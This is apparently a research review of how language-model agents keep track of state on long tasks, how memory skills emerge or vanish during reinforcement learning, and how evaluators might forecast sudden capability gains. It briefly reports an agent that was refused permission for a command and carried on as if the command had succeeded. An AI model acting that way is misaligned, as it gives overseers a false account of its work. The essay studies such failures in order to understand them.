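A good plan fails if the agent is wrong about its current situation. Suppose an agent has to fetch a parcel from a locked study. It finds a key in the kitchen drawer, unlocks the study, and leaves the key on the desk while it picks up the parcel. Later it needs the same key for the cellar. If it still has the key recorded as being in the drawer, it will walk back to the kitchen for nothing, and each step of that walk will look sensible on its own.

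After each action, the agent has to update its record of the current state by adding what has become true (the key is on the desk) and deleting what is no longer true (the key is in the drawer). It also has to look up the right entry when a later action depends on it. Adding rooms and objects makes the record longer, while adding conditions, such as a cellar door that opens only with the alarm off, makes each action depend on more entries. If each entry is correct 99% of the time, an action that depends on six entries relies on at least one wrong entry about 6% of the time, compared with 1% for an action that depends on one.

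Language-model agents are also limited by the context window, which is the amount of text a model can read at once. On a long task, the software around the model eventually has to remove older text. It usually has the model summarize that text first, and the agent loses anything that is in neither the summary nor a file.

### How lost state shows up in failed runs

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 agents on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measured a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it, so an agent's wasted moves didn't count. A language model sorted the failures into seven overlapping categories. As tasks grew longer, planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate.

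Some of the other categories also involve state. In one example, the system refused an agent permission to run a command, and the agent carried on as if the command had worked. The judging model agreed well with human labels, but the researchers checked this on only 40 runs.

Agents can also fail on long tasks without losing track of the state. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions by following links through a network of facts. The agents could see the full state and a score for each possible next move. Accuracy still fell quickly as questions required more links, because the agents often chose a first move that scored well but didn't lead to the answer. When the researchers forced a correct first move, choosing one step at a time worked as well as looking ahead. A fall in success on longer tasks therefore doesn't show that poor state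 tracking is the cause.

The fault can also be outside the model. In one of Yang and colleagues' terminal-agent campaigns, the requested summary length didn't match the space available, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The agents repeated finished work, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. If developers fixed such a fault partway through training, the success rate could jump without the model learning anything.

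### A puzzle with a known state

To tell whether an agent lost track of the state or made a bad choice, researchers need to compare its record with the truth at every step. Song and Cai did this in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, using three simulated environments they built: a building with keys and locked doors, a chain of software tools, and a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers. At each step, the agent chose an action, saw the result, and rewrote its record of the situation.

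The main experiment used the object puzzle, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent and a limit of 40 steps. Size is the total number of rooms, containers and items, and dependency is the number of conditions attached to each subgoal. Each success rate comes from 100 runs:

| Size | Dependency 1 | Dependency 2 | Dependency 4 | Dependency 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
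| 20 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Before running the experiment, Song and Cai chose a statistical test for a drop of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring sizes, and the results passed it easily.

They also measured how much the facts in the agent's record overlapped with the true ones, and counted the record as having failed once the overlap averaged less than half over five steps. In most of the collapsed runs where both the record and the actions failed, the record failed first, with a median lead of two steps. The first invalid action never came before the record failed in any of these runs.

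This order suggests that agents acted badly because their records were wrong, but the evidence is indirect. Song and Cai had predicted that the record and the actions would fail together, and adopted this explanation only after that prediction proved wrong. They also acknowledge that part of the lag might arise because agents always act first and then update the record. A stronger test would be to correct the record during a failing run and see whether the agent recovered.

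### Can compounding errors explain the fall?

Each size in the grid is double the last, so a fairly smooth decline could look abrupt. If errors simply compound, the success rate is the per-step reliability raised to the 40th power. At size 5, all 100 runs succeeded, so the true success rate is probably at least 97%, which corresponds to an error rate of at most 0.075% per step. At size 20, none of the 100 runs succeeded, so the true success rate is probably at most 3%, which corresponds to an error rate of at least 8.4% per step.

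The error rate would therefore have to grow at least 112-fold while the size grew fourfold, or roughly as the 3.4th power of size. That is steep but conceivable, since the total number of errors would already grow as the square of the size if each entry became more error-prone in proportion to the length of the record. At the two lowest dependency levels, however, the agent was still perfect at size 10, so the whole increase would have to happen within one doubling of size, which requires a power of about 6.8.

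Song and Cai also tested the sizes in between at the lowest dependency level:

| Size | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 78% | 52% | 1.3% | 2% |

For compounding errors to explain this sudden drop, the error rate per step would have to rise from 0.6% at size 13 to about 10% at size 15, or roughly as the 20th power of size. Steady compounding is therefore unlikely to explain this model's results on this puzzle. The puzzle itself may contribute to the drop, because it has three subgoals at size 10 and four at size 20. If the fourth is added at size 14 or 15, the task would suddenly become longer there.

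It is less clear that sharp collapse is common. Song and Cai chose the object puzzle after a pilot with ten runs per setting, using a rule they had fixed beforehand. The rule required success to fall steadily by at least 20 points as dependency rose, and to do so in a similar way for two models. The other two environments did not meet these criteria. The choice was open and principled, but it favoured an environment with steep drops.

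Other models also behaved differently. With the lowest dependency, GPT-4o mini fell from 92% at size 10 to 46% at size 20, which compounding could explain with a power of about 3.2. Its success rate fell below 50% at about size 19, compared with 16 for GPT-4o and 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models move the boundary outward, but GPT-4o mini is a counterexample because it is smaller and weaker than GPT-4o. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so these results are weak evidence of where the boundary lies for current systems.

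### From a sharp boundary to a sudden onset

Song and Cai did not train any models, so their cliff is an abrupt change with task difficulty, not with training. It would produce an abrupt onset during training only if training moved the cliff toward harder tasks and kept it sharp, though the cliff could move gradually.

For example, suppose training shifts Claude Haiku 4.5's results by one unit of size every 100 steps, so that after 100 steps it handles size 14 as well as it originally handled size 13. A puzzle of size 20 would then go from almost certain failure to mastery within 300 steps, while the average over puzzles of sizes 11 to 40 would climb steadily:

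| Training step | 0 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at size 20 | 0% | 1% | 52% | 78% | 100% |
| Average success, sizes 11–40 | 11% | 28% | 31% | 35% | 38% |

The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 240 steps for a puzzle of any size. The plateau before it lasts about 520 steps at size 20 and 2,500 at size 40, so the onset looks more abrupt on larger puzzles.

Nobody has yet shown that training moves the boundary in this way. Training might instead make the fall in success more gradual, as it is for GPT-4o mini, and success on each puzzle would then rise more slowly. GRPO learns nothing from a puzzle the model always fails, so the learning signal would also have to come from smaller puzzles, as in Huang and colleagues' theory of mixed task lengths. Testing successive checkpoints on the same grid of puzzles would test the idea directly.

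### Training an agent to keep notes

Several groups have used reinforcement learning to train agents to manage their own context. They usually treat writing a summary or note as another action the agent can take. In *CompactionRL* (2026), the agent summarises its work when the context is nearly full, then continues from the summary and its most recent steps. The quality of the summary matters, since success on software-repair tasks changed substantially when the researchers kept the same acting model but changed the model that wrote the summaries.

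In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tracked a memory skill in unusual detail as they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO on shopping, software repair, research questions and machine-learning projects. Before its context was cleared, the agent had to save a continuation file, which it could later choose to open. It could also keep any other files it chose. The reward came almost entirely from the tasks themselves.

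The researchers counted episodes in which the agent saved something beyond the required file, retrieved it later, and used it in the task. This happened in 8.0% of episodes during the first 50 updates and 20.9% during the last 50. The ten-update running average reached the researchers' 50% mark at update 54 and their 90% mark at update 79.

The change looks gradual. The ten-update average took 25 updates to get from one mark to the other, and would have taken only about four if the skill had appeared all at once. The behaviour was also fairly common from the start, so there was no long plateau near zero. However, the figures combine four kinds of task, so a jump in one of them might not show.

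Part of the gain came from fewer failed commands. The share of attempted memory operations that ran correctly rose from 72.8% to 86.8%. That improvement alone would raise the success rate for a sequence of two operations by a factor of 1.4, but the rate of complete sequences rose by a factor of 2.6, so the agent must also have become better at deciding what to save or when to use it.

To test whether the saved information mattered, Luo and colleagues emptied the trained agent's memory files just after its context was first cleared. Average success fell by 14.1 percentage points. Replacing the contents with notes from a different task lowered it by 11.5 points. They ran these tests only after training, so the results don't show when the agent began to depend on its notes.

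A follow-up, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), reports that a trained agent wrote its continuation note 5.2 times per episode, up from 1.7 before training, and read nearly all of these notes back. But the agent learned by distillation, in which a model learns to match a teacher, so the result is not evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Memory skills that vanish or never appear

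Luo and colleagues also trained the same model with six dedicated memory tools in place of ordinary files. The agent tried to use these tools only 53 times in about 262,000 responses, and 49 of the attempts were malformed. It never completed a sequence of saving, retrieving and using information. Before training, the model already gave higher probabilities to file commands than to the new tools, so reinforcement learning had many more examples of file use to reinforce. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a similar threshold in a simpler setting, where a model learned a new action only if enough groups of attempts contained a success that used it.

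A memory skill can also disappear even when it is common enough to reinforce. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about whole books with a context window that could hold only a small part of each one. The agent could search the book and write notes to carry across context windows. Before training, about 6% of its runs contained valid notes. At that rate, 39% of groups of eight runs would include at least one run with valid notes.

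Under reinforcement learning alone, use of the notes fell to almost zero within 20 steps and stayed there. Accuracy still reached 57.5%, compared with 36.9% for the starting model, even though the starting model's figure included retries. The trained agent used only about 12,000 tokens per question, so it could usually finish before its context filled up. Finishing early was apparently an easier way to earn reward than learning to take good notes.

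This easier strategy limited how accurate the agent could become. Zhang and colleagues got better results by first fine-tuning the model on about 6,000 example runs to which a larger model had added useful notes. Reinforcement learning then made the note-taking reliable, and accuracy reached 66.3%. An evaluator who tracked only accuracy in the first run would have seen steady improvement while the agent was abandoning the skill it needed for harder questions.

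### What the other learning curves can show

None of the other published learning curves clearly shows state management appearing abruptly. Some are gradual, and the rest are too coarse or measure something else.

*Accordion-Thinking* (2026) has one of the more direct measures of this skill. Its model replaces each finished part of its reasoning with a short summary. During training, the researchers compared the model's accuracy when it could see only these summaries with its accuracy when it could see all of its earlier reasoning. The gap narrowed and eventually disappeared. This suggests that the model gradually got better at keeping the information it needed, though its reasoning problems didn't involve a changing environment.

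*MEM1* (2025) describes an agent that learned to carry a compact memory from one turn to the next. The agent showed little ability for the first 50 training steps. Its reward then rose gradually as it learned to put its searches and answers in the required format, so formatting, rather than memory, seems to have ended the plateau. The reward grew more slowly between steps 150 and 200, and the agent settled into a consistent strategy after step 250.

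Counting memory operations can be misleading too. In *Memex(RL)*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to store full tool outputs under short labels and reopen them when needed. During training, its success rate rose from about 20% to over 90%, while it went from compressing its context 6.5 times per task to 3. The best use of memory also depends on the task. In *MemHarness* (2026), agents rejected about 9% of retrieved memories in a household simulation and 56% in an online shop.

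Other runs are too short or too sparsely tested to show whether skills appear abruptly. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) reports gains on easy, medium and hard problems, but training lasted 50 steps, too few to reveal a skill that appears only after a plateau of a few hundred steps.

The curve that most resembles grokking comes from *Supersede* (2026), which trained a model to use the latest version of a fact after an earlier one had gone out of date. Reward on artificial training examples climbed from 0.66 to 0.97. Accuracy on real conversations stayed flat until step 100, when the training reward was nearly at its maximum, then rose from 9.0% to 12.8% and finally 16.7%. Training stopped there because almost every group of attempts had succeeded, which left GRPO with no signal. The test had 78 questions, so the rise amounts to six more correct answers, spread over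 two checkpoints.

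## Training curves of language-model agents on long tasks

Published training runs of whole agents are the most direct evidence on whether long-task skills appear suddenly. In several large runs, the success rate rises from the first training steps, then more slowly. But developers usually choose starting models and tasks that give early successes, and they mostly publish averages over many tasks. The curves could therefore look smooth even if some skills appeared abruptly.

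Three training runs cover different kinds of work. Yang and colleagues trained T1 to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, which can take 12 hours per paper. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing Python code.

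| | T1 | KLong | AppWorld run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3.5-122B after supervised training | GLM-4.5-Air (106B) after supervised training | Qwen3-14B, no added supervised training |
| Training tasks | 15,000 terminal tasks | Papers from major conferences | 90 app tasks |
| Reward | Number of checks passed | Score from a judging model | 1 if every check passes, otherwise 0 |
| Published scores | Every 10 steps | After each of three stages | Every step, on the training tasks |
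| Test score before and after | 49.4% to 64.0% | 55.9 to 62.6 out of 100 | 22.8% to 79.5% |

### Early gains without a plateau

T1's test was Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that were not in its training data:

| Training step | 0 | 10 | 20–60 | 70 | 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 49.4% | 56.2% | 55.1–57.3% | 61.8% | 64.0% |
| Equivalent number of tasks | 44 | 50 | 49–51 | 55 | 57 |

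Nearly half of the gain came in the first ten steps, but this was not an abrupt onset because no plateau preceded it. The later rise is harder to classify because it followed about 50 flat steps but may have taken anywhere from a few steps to 50. It also amounts to only about seven tasks, and repeated tests of a single checkpoint can differ by about three.

The training reward rose from about 5 passed checks per attempt to about 7 in the first 50 steps, then stayed level while the benchmark score climbed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent was changing which checks it passed. The benchmark counts only completed tasks, so an agent that finishes more of its nearly complete tasks can raise its score without passing more checks overall.

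KLong's average score rose in each of its three stages of reinforcement learning, from 55.9 to 57.3, 58.7 and then 62.6. The judging model gives credit for each part of a paper that the agent reproduces, so the score can rise long before the agent reproduces a whole paper.

The AppWorld run gives a closer view because every training step included 32 attempts at each of the 90 tasks. At first, the agent failed all 32 attempts at some tasks, but within about ten steps this no longer happened. A task with a 5% success rate would still fail 32 times in a row 19% of the time, so by then the agent must have been succeeding more often than that on nearly every task. No training task can therefore have had a long plateau. The agent continued to have both successes and failures on the hardest tasks long after it had mastered the easier ones. For many of these hard tasks, the rise in success rate lasted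 longer than the plateau before it, so the improvement was gradual.

This run also succeeded with a pure outcome reward, whereas DELTA's hardest puzzles needed partial credit first. When Pu and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the final test score was about the same (77.7%). The run probably didn't need partial credit because its starting model already completed 22.8% of AppWorld's test tasks. Large groups of attempts may have helped too. With 8 attempts per task instead of 32, the final score was 63.1%, although that run had only a quarter as many attempts in total.

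### How developers start beyond the plateau

Supervised training before reinforcement learning can remove a plateau by making early successes more common. For KLong, Liu and colleagues collected thousands of long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They cut these into overlapping pieces that fit in the context window, and began each piece with the part in which the agent reads the paper. Training on these pieces raised the average score from 38.6 to 55.9 and the length of an attempt from 115 turns to 733. Later reinforcement learning added 6.7 points in total. If KLong acquired some skill suddenly, it may well have done so before reinforcement learning began.

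T1's developers also trained the critic in advance. In an earlier run with an untrained critic, the critic's predictions were so poor for about half the run that using them as a baseline added noise to the updates. This noise could also cause a flat start, although a better critic did not raise the reward in smaller trial runs.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can have a similar effect, because the harder tasks take over as the source of learning signal when the easier ones stop providing it. This happened in AppWorld, where the hardest tasks provided a signal for longest. When Pu and colleagues left those tasks out, the final test score fell by 6 points.

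Reinforcement learning raised T1's success on Terminal-Bench's medium tasks from 58% to 78%, but on hard tasks only from 30% to 33%. One reason may be that T1 practised hard tasks less than the training set suggests. At each step, the training program launched about 560 attempts, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. Yang and colleagues warn that this favours quick tasks. A skill needed only on slow tasks could therefore appear late or not at all.

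Developers can also lengthen the attempts as training proceeds. Ordinary training on long interactions is often unstable, so Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, started with a low limit on the number of turns and raised it in stages. They report that this made training steadier and more efficient for models of about 7 billion parameters in five kinds of environment.

Raising the turn limit during training can itself cause a jump in success. If a task needs at least 12 turns, success stays at zero under limits of 5 and 10 turns, however skilled the agent becomes, and may rise suddenly when the limit reaches 15. KLong's time limit grew from two hours to four and then six, so its training reward has the same problem. Testing every checkpoint under the same limit would avoid this.

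### A small share of long examples

Outsiders rarely know which long tasks were in a commercial model's pretraining data. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* by training small models from random weights in invented worlds. The agent has to make a target item by combining ingredients, some of which it must make first, and its inventory includes items it doesn't need. Short tasks take up to 5 steps, middle ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 or more.

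A model pretrained only on short tasks solved 93.1% of short test tasks within eight attempts, but 0.8% of middle-length ones and none of the long ones. It had learned the individual steps but could not chain them. Adding 5% of the available middle-length examples raised success on middle-length tasks to 51.9%. The effect on long tasks was smaller. A model that had seen all the short and middle-length examples solved 2.7% of long tasks, and adding 5% of the long examples raised this to 11.5%.

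These gains, which Men and colleagues describe as a sudden jump, appeared as training data was added, not over the course of training. Other results from the same experiment are erratic. Average success per attempt on middle-length tasks was 45% with 5% of the middle-length examples, 49% with half of them and 88% with all of them. It fell to 42% when 5% of the long examples were also included. Swings this large suggest that repeat runs might give quite different results.

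The form of the examples also mattered. Models that learned to write out how the available recipes would change the situation before acting had a success rate on long tasks 45.8 percentage points higher than models that learned to choose an action directly. The models that chose directly learned faster at the start, so the weaker method would have looked better in an early test.

### When an outcome reward has nothing to reinforce

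Men and colleagues then tested where reinforcement learning could improve such models. They pretrained three versions on different mixtures of good planning examples and poor ones, in which the agent picks actions directly and often wrongly. They trained each version further with GRPO and a pass/fail reward, or with on-policy distillation, in which a stronger teacher model corrects every token of the model's own attempts. These are the average success rates over short, middle and long test tasks:

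| Poor examples in pretraining | Before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on middle tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| As many as good ones | 26.1% | 36.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| Twice as many as good ones | 15.2% | 22.6% | 14.9% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

GRPO worked when the model had a mixture of good and poor habits and succeeded often enough for training to distinguish between them. It failed when the worst-prepared model trained on medium-length or long tasks. Men and colleagues attribute this failure to the difficulty of working out which actions in a long attempt deserve credit. Uniform failure may explain part of the result more simply, because this model never completed a long test task before the extra training. In some of the hardest settings, the weights had not changed in the early GRPO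 checkpoints.

Distillation does not need successes, because the teacher provides corrections throughout even a failed attempt. But it depends on the teacher, and when the teacher had learned different recipes for the same items, distillation damaged what the student already knew without fully replacing it. In the middle row of the table, GRPO also preserved more variety. After training on long tasks, the GRPO model solved 54.7% of test tasks within eight attempts, compared with 46.4% for the distilled model.

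These GRPO runs lasted at most about 75 steps, compared with about 450 for DELTA's plateau, so they can't show whether a jump would have come later. An early T1 experiment with GRPO was also too short to establish a plateau, although the model solved 46 of the 89 benchmark tasks at both step 10 and step 20.

A plateau can also come from faults outside the model, like the failed summaries in one of the T1 campaigns. Pu and colleagues' runs on AppWorld levelled off at about 47% because faults in the environment silently corrupted attempts. After they made their servers reliable, similar runs reached 73–74%.

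### How an average hides jumps

A smooth average is compatible with abrupt learning on every single task. Suppose an agent trains on 100 tasks for 1,000 steps. Success on each task stays at zero until a certain date and then climbs to 100% within ten steps. If the dates are evenly spread, one task is climbing at any moment. Halfway through training, it is the turn of task 51:

| Training step | 500 | 502 | 504 | 506 | 508 | 510 |
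|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on task 51 | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Average over 100 tasks | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.6% | 50.8% | 51.0% |

The success rate on each task takes 8 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, while the average takes 800 and rises in a straight line. If the tasks are learned at random times instead of evenly spaced ones, the average deviates from that line, typically by about 5 percentage points near the middle. A developer could extrapolate this average quite accurately and still be unable to predict when the agent will master a particular task.

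When the success rate on each task rises quickly, the average curve shows roughly what share of the tasks the agent has learned so far. It jumps only if the agent learns many tasks at about the same time, as probably happened with DELTA's similar puzzles. An agent's training set usually contains tasks that need different skills, so a smooth average is much weaker evidence about how individual skills develop than it would be for a set of similar tasks.

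Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory of supervised learning on the same idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They propose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, or quanta, which the network either has or lacks. It learns the most frequently useful pieces first. Suppose the $k$-th piece matters for a share of examples proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. After the network has learned the first $n$ pieces, the avoidable error that remains is proportional to

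$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

This is a power law, the smooth curve that researchers usually find when they plot a language model's loss against its size or training data. For example, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and each piece takes a fixed number of relevant examples to learn. If the network learns the 10th piece at step 100, it learns the 20th at step 400 and the 40th at step 1,600. The remaining error halves each time training becomes four times as long, even if the network learns each piece abruptly. When Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on many parity problems at once, the error on each problem dropped abruptly while the average error declined smoothly.

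The theory doesn't transfer directly to agents. In supervised learning, when a model learns each skill depends mainly on how often it is needed in the data. Under an outcome reward, it also depends on how often the model already succeeds, so a model can learn a common but difficult skill late. Skills may also be less separate than in the theory, since an agent that gets better at recovering from errors can improve on many tasks at once.

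### Results for individual tasks

The nearest thing to per-task curves comes from KLong, whose developers published a score for each of the 20 papers in their test at every stage. These are four of them, with the average over all 20:

| Paper | Before reinforcement learning | 2-hour limit | 4-hour limit | 6-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined coreset selection | 57.6 | 68.8 | 71.4 | 82.1 |
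| Adaptive pruning | 31.1 | 60.7 | 30.8 | 63.6 |
| Stochastic interpolants | 80.8 | 49.7 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| FTRL | 42.6 | 1.3 | 35.8 | 35.6 |
| Average of all 20 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 58.7 | 62.6 |

The agent's score rose at every stage on only 5 of the 20 papers, and on 6 it ended lower than before reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the average rose by 1.4 points, while the typical paper's score rose or fell by about 16. Individual scores therefore changed much more than the steady average suggests, but the changes don't look like skills arriving one by one, because a skill the agent has mastered should not disappear at the next stage and then return, as the score for adaptive pruning did. Much of this movement is probably chance variation between attempts, and the published table has no error ranges to help separate it from learning.

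A better test is to count how many groups of attempts at the same task contain both successes and failures, which is possible because group methods such as GRPO already record several attempts at each task. Suppose the average success rate is 50%. If tasks jump one at a time, as in the example with 100 tasks, at most about one group in a hundred is mixed. If all the tasks improve together and each stands at 50%, nearly every group is mixed.

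By this test, the model in the AppWorld run seems to have improved gradually on many tasks at once. Groups with no successes vanished early, and mixed groups remained common on the hardest tasks until late in training. A series of hidden jumps would have left many tasks at zero for most of the run. The result covers only 90 tasks, on which the starting model already had some success. Other developers could make the same check on their own logs with almost no extra work.

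### Sudden losses

Agents can also lose ability abruptly during training. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters on three small games for 100 to 200 steps, and a 3-billion-parameter model on a simulated online shop. They tested the agents on 256 fixed starting situations per environment. Training succeeded in the shop, where the model did well from the start, but in the games success often rose at first and then collapsed.

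Before a collapse, the agents' reasoning became repetitive. In a game of choosing between options with uncertain payoffs (Bandit), early attempts considered what each option might mean, while later ones repeated a fixed template. Wang and colleagues call this an "echo trap", in which training keeps reinforcing a phrasing that once earned a reward until the agent stops exploring. They looked for warning signs in the spread of rewards between attempts and in the size of the updates:

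| Game | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Spike in update size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

In Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards fell 50 steps before training collapsed, but in Sokoban it gave no advance warning. A falling spread also doesn't always mean collapse, because rewards become just as uniform when an agent masters its tasks, as in the AppWorld run, where training reward passed 0.99 without a collapse.

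In Frozen Lake, training with PPO on only the 75% of tasks with the most varied rewards delayed the collapse from about step 100 to step 140, and using only the top 50% prevented it during the run. Pu and colleagues instead used a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, the variety of the agent's output collapsed after about step 70 and its score on separate development tasks stalled at 81.6%, while the run with the penalty kept improving to 87.3%.

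Collapses also complicate safety tests. An evaluator who tests only the final checkpoint of a collapsed run might conclude that the model never acquired a skill, even though a checkpoint from 20 steps earlier still has it.

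## Forecasting an onset before it happens

How often evaluators test a model limits what they can forecast. Suppose a skill stays at 0% for 450 training steps and then rises to nearly 100% within 50. An evaluator who tests every 500 steps sees 0% at the start and nearly 100% at the next test. Testing every 100 steps gives no more warning, because the readings are 0% at step 400 and nearly 100% at step 500. Testing every 10 steps gives four readings during the rise, the first 40 steps before the rise ends.

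A thorough evaluation may take longer than those 40 steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the nonprofit needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model. METR runs the model six times on each task, and if the true success rate were 5%, all six runs would fail about 74% of the time. Developers can save checkpoints often and test them afterwards, which shows the shape of the rise but comes too late for a warning. To forecast an onset, evaluators need either a curve they can extrapolate or something measurable that changes before the success rate does.

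### Extrapolating a training run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, predicted the later part of long training runs from the earlier part. They used a sigmoid, a curve that starts slowly, steepens and then levels off:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R(C)$ is the average success rate on held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours of training, $R_0$ is the starting rate and $A$ is the ceiling. The model has made half of its total gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steep the rise is.

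The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted a success-rate ceiling of 64.5%, and the rate levelled off near 65%. Across three repeats of a smaller run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 1.5 percentage points. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same half of the long run.

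The fitted value of $B$ in that run was 1.70. With this value, going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes about 13 times as much compute, so the rise lasts about 12 times as long as the stretch before it. The same formula can describe an abrupt onset, since the rise becomes shorter than the stretch before it once $B$ exceeds about 6.3. The difficulty is estimating the parameters before the rise has begun. These two invented curves both have $B = 2$:

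| GPU-hours | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with a maximum of 60 points and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 12.0 | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| Gain with a maximum of 15 points and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 5,000 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 7.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 |

No realistic test could tell them apart at 1,000 GPU-hours, yet one ends almost four times as high as the other.

Khatri and colleagues did not try to forecast an onset. Their fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 1,000 steps in most of their runs. Reward rose quickly during this phase, and in less stable runs it sometimes flattened too early. In the stable runs, including the early phase barely changed the fitted curve. But a late onset like the one in DELTA, about 450 steps after the switch to an outcome reward, would fall within the omitted phase. Both projects used 48 prompts per step and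 16 attempts at each prompt, so their step counts are roughly comparable. Khatri and colleagues also tested only every 100 steps and averaged over 1,000 problems, which would hide a quick rise on a few of them.

Such a forecast holds for only one training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the performance ceiling from 52% to 61%. The first recipe tested became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than a tenth of the responses exceeded the length limit. Multi-turn training and agents are left to future work.

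In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared the sigmoid with a simpler curve in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $B_{\text{lin}}$ is the slope and $C_{\text{ref}}$ a reference amount of compute. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable, and both fitted very well (the average $R^2$ was above 0.99). Beyond that they diverged, and each won once. A model trained on mathematics kept improving as the simpler curve predicted, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Extrapolations were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

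A good fit is therefore weak evidence for a forecast. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of training, both formulas closely approximate the same underlying process over a limited range. Their proof starts after an initial phase of training, so it can't help forecast an onset any more than the fits can. The simpler curve also can't represent a plateau followed by a jump.

### Early signs on a single task

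An evaluator concerned about one dangerous skill needs a warning about that skill, even if the average over many tasks is easy to extrapolate. The most direct method is to sample a very large number of attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' model, pass@k with a large $k$ depends mainly on problems with success rates around $1/k$. Pass@1000 would therefore start to rise when a skill succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, long before a single attempt is likely to work.

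Predicting when a skill will appear from those rare successes is much harder. Suppose an evaluator measures a success rate of 0.01% at step 0 and 0.02% at step 100. If the rate keeps doubling every hundred steps, it reaches 50% around step 1,230. If it grows in proportion to its own square, as in the two-action example of policy gradient, it reaches 50% at step 200. Another measurement at step 150 could distinguish the two cases, because the rate would be 0.028% in the first and 0.04% in the second. But this would take about 100,000 attempts, which would yield about 28 successes in the first case and 40 in the second. A run of DELTA's size makes that many attempts only every 130 steps, so the evaluator would have to sample extra attempts quickly. Extrapolation is also impossible if there are no successes at all.

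Partial credit takes less compute to measure, and it registers progress before the first complete success. However, an average can hide a part that the agent almost always fails. For example, on a task with five independent parts, one agent might get each of four parts right 90% of the time and the fifth 1% of the time, while another gets every part right 72% of the time. Both earn 72% partial credit, but the first completes the task on 0.7% of attempts and the second on 19%. Evaluators should therefore measure each part separately and focus on the least reliable one.

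Even then the signal can be ambiguous. Partial credit levelled off on both the HAS and PREPEND puzzles in DELTA, but only HAS later jumped. Son and colleagues' forecasts for Korean reasoning problems failed at the last step, which a pass/fail score depends on.

Another option is to fine-tune a copy of the current model on some solved examples. If the skill appears after a little fine-tuning, ordinary training may be close to producing it. However, solved examples may not exist for a dangerous task, and the fine-tuning might teach the skill instead of revealing it. Evaluators could check for that by fine-tuning an earlier checkpoint on the same examples. If the earlier checkpoint learns just as fast, the training between the two checkpoints has not brought the skill any closer.

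Fine-tuning can also give a false alarm. In the MEMENTO experiments, it would have predicted a note-taking skill that reinforcement learning alone never produced.

Internal measures could in principle give the earliest warning. When AlphaZero was trained on Hex, a probe for the bridge concept would have given a warning, but only to researchers who knew to look for that concept. The progress measures for modular addition required the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cautions against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network, so a rising probe score justifies more frequent testing but is not yet a forecast.

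### METR's time horizon

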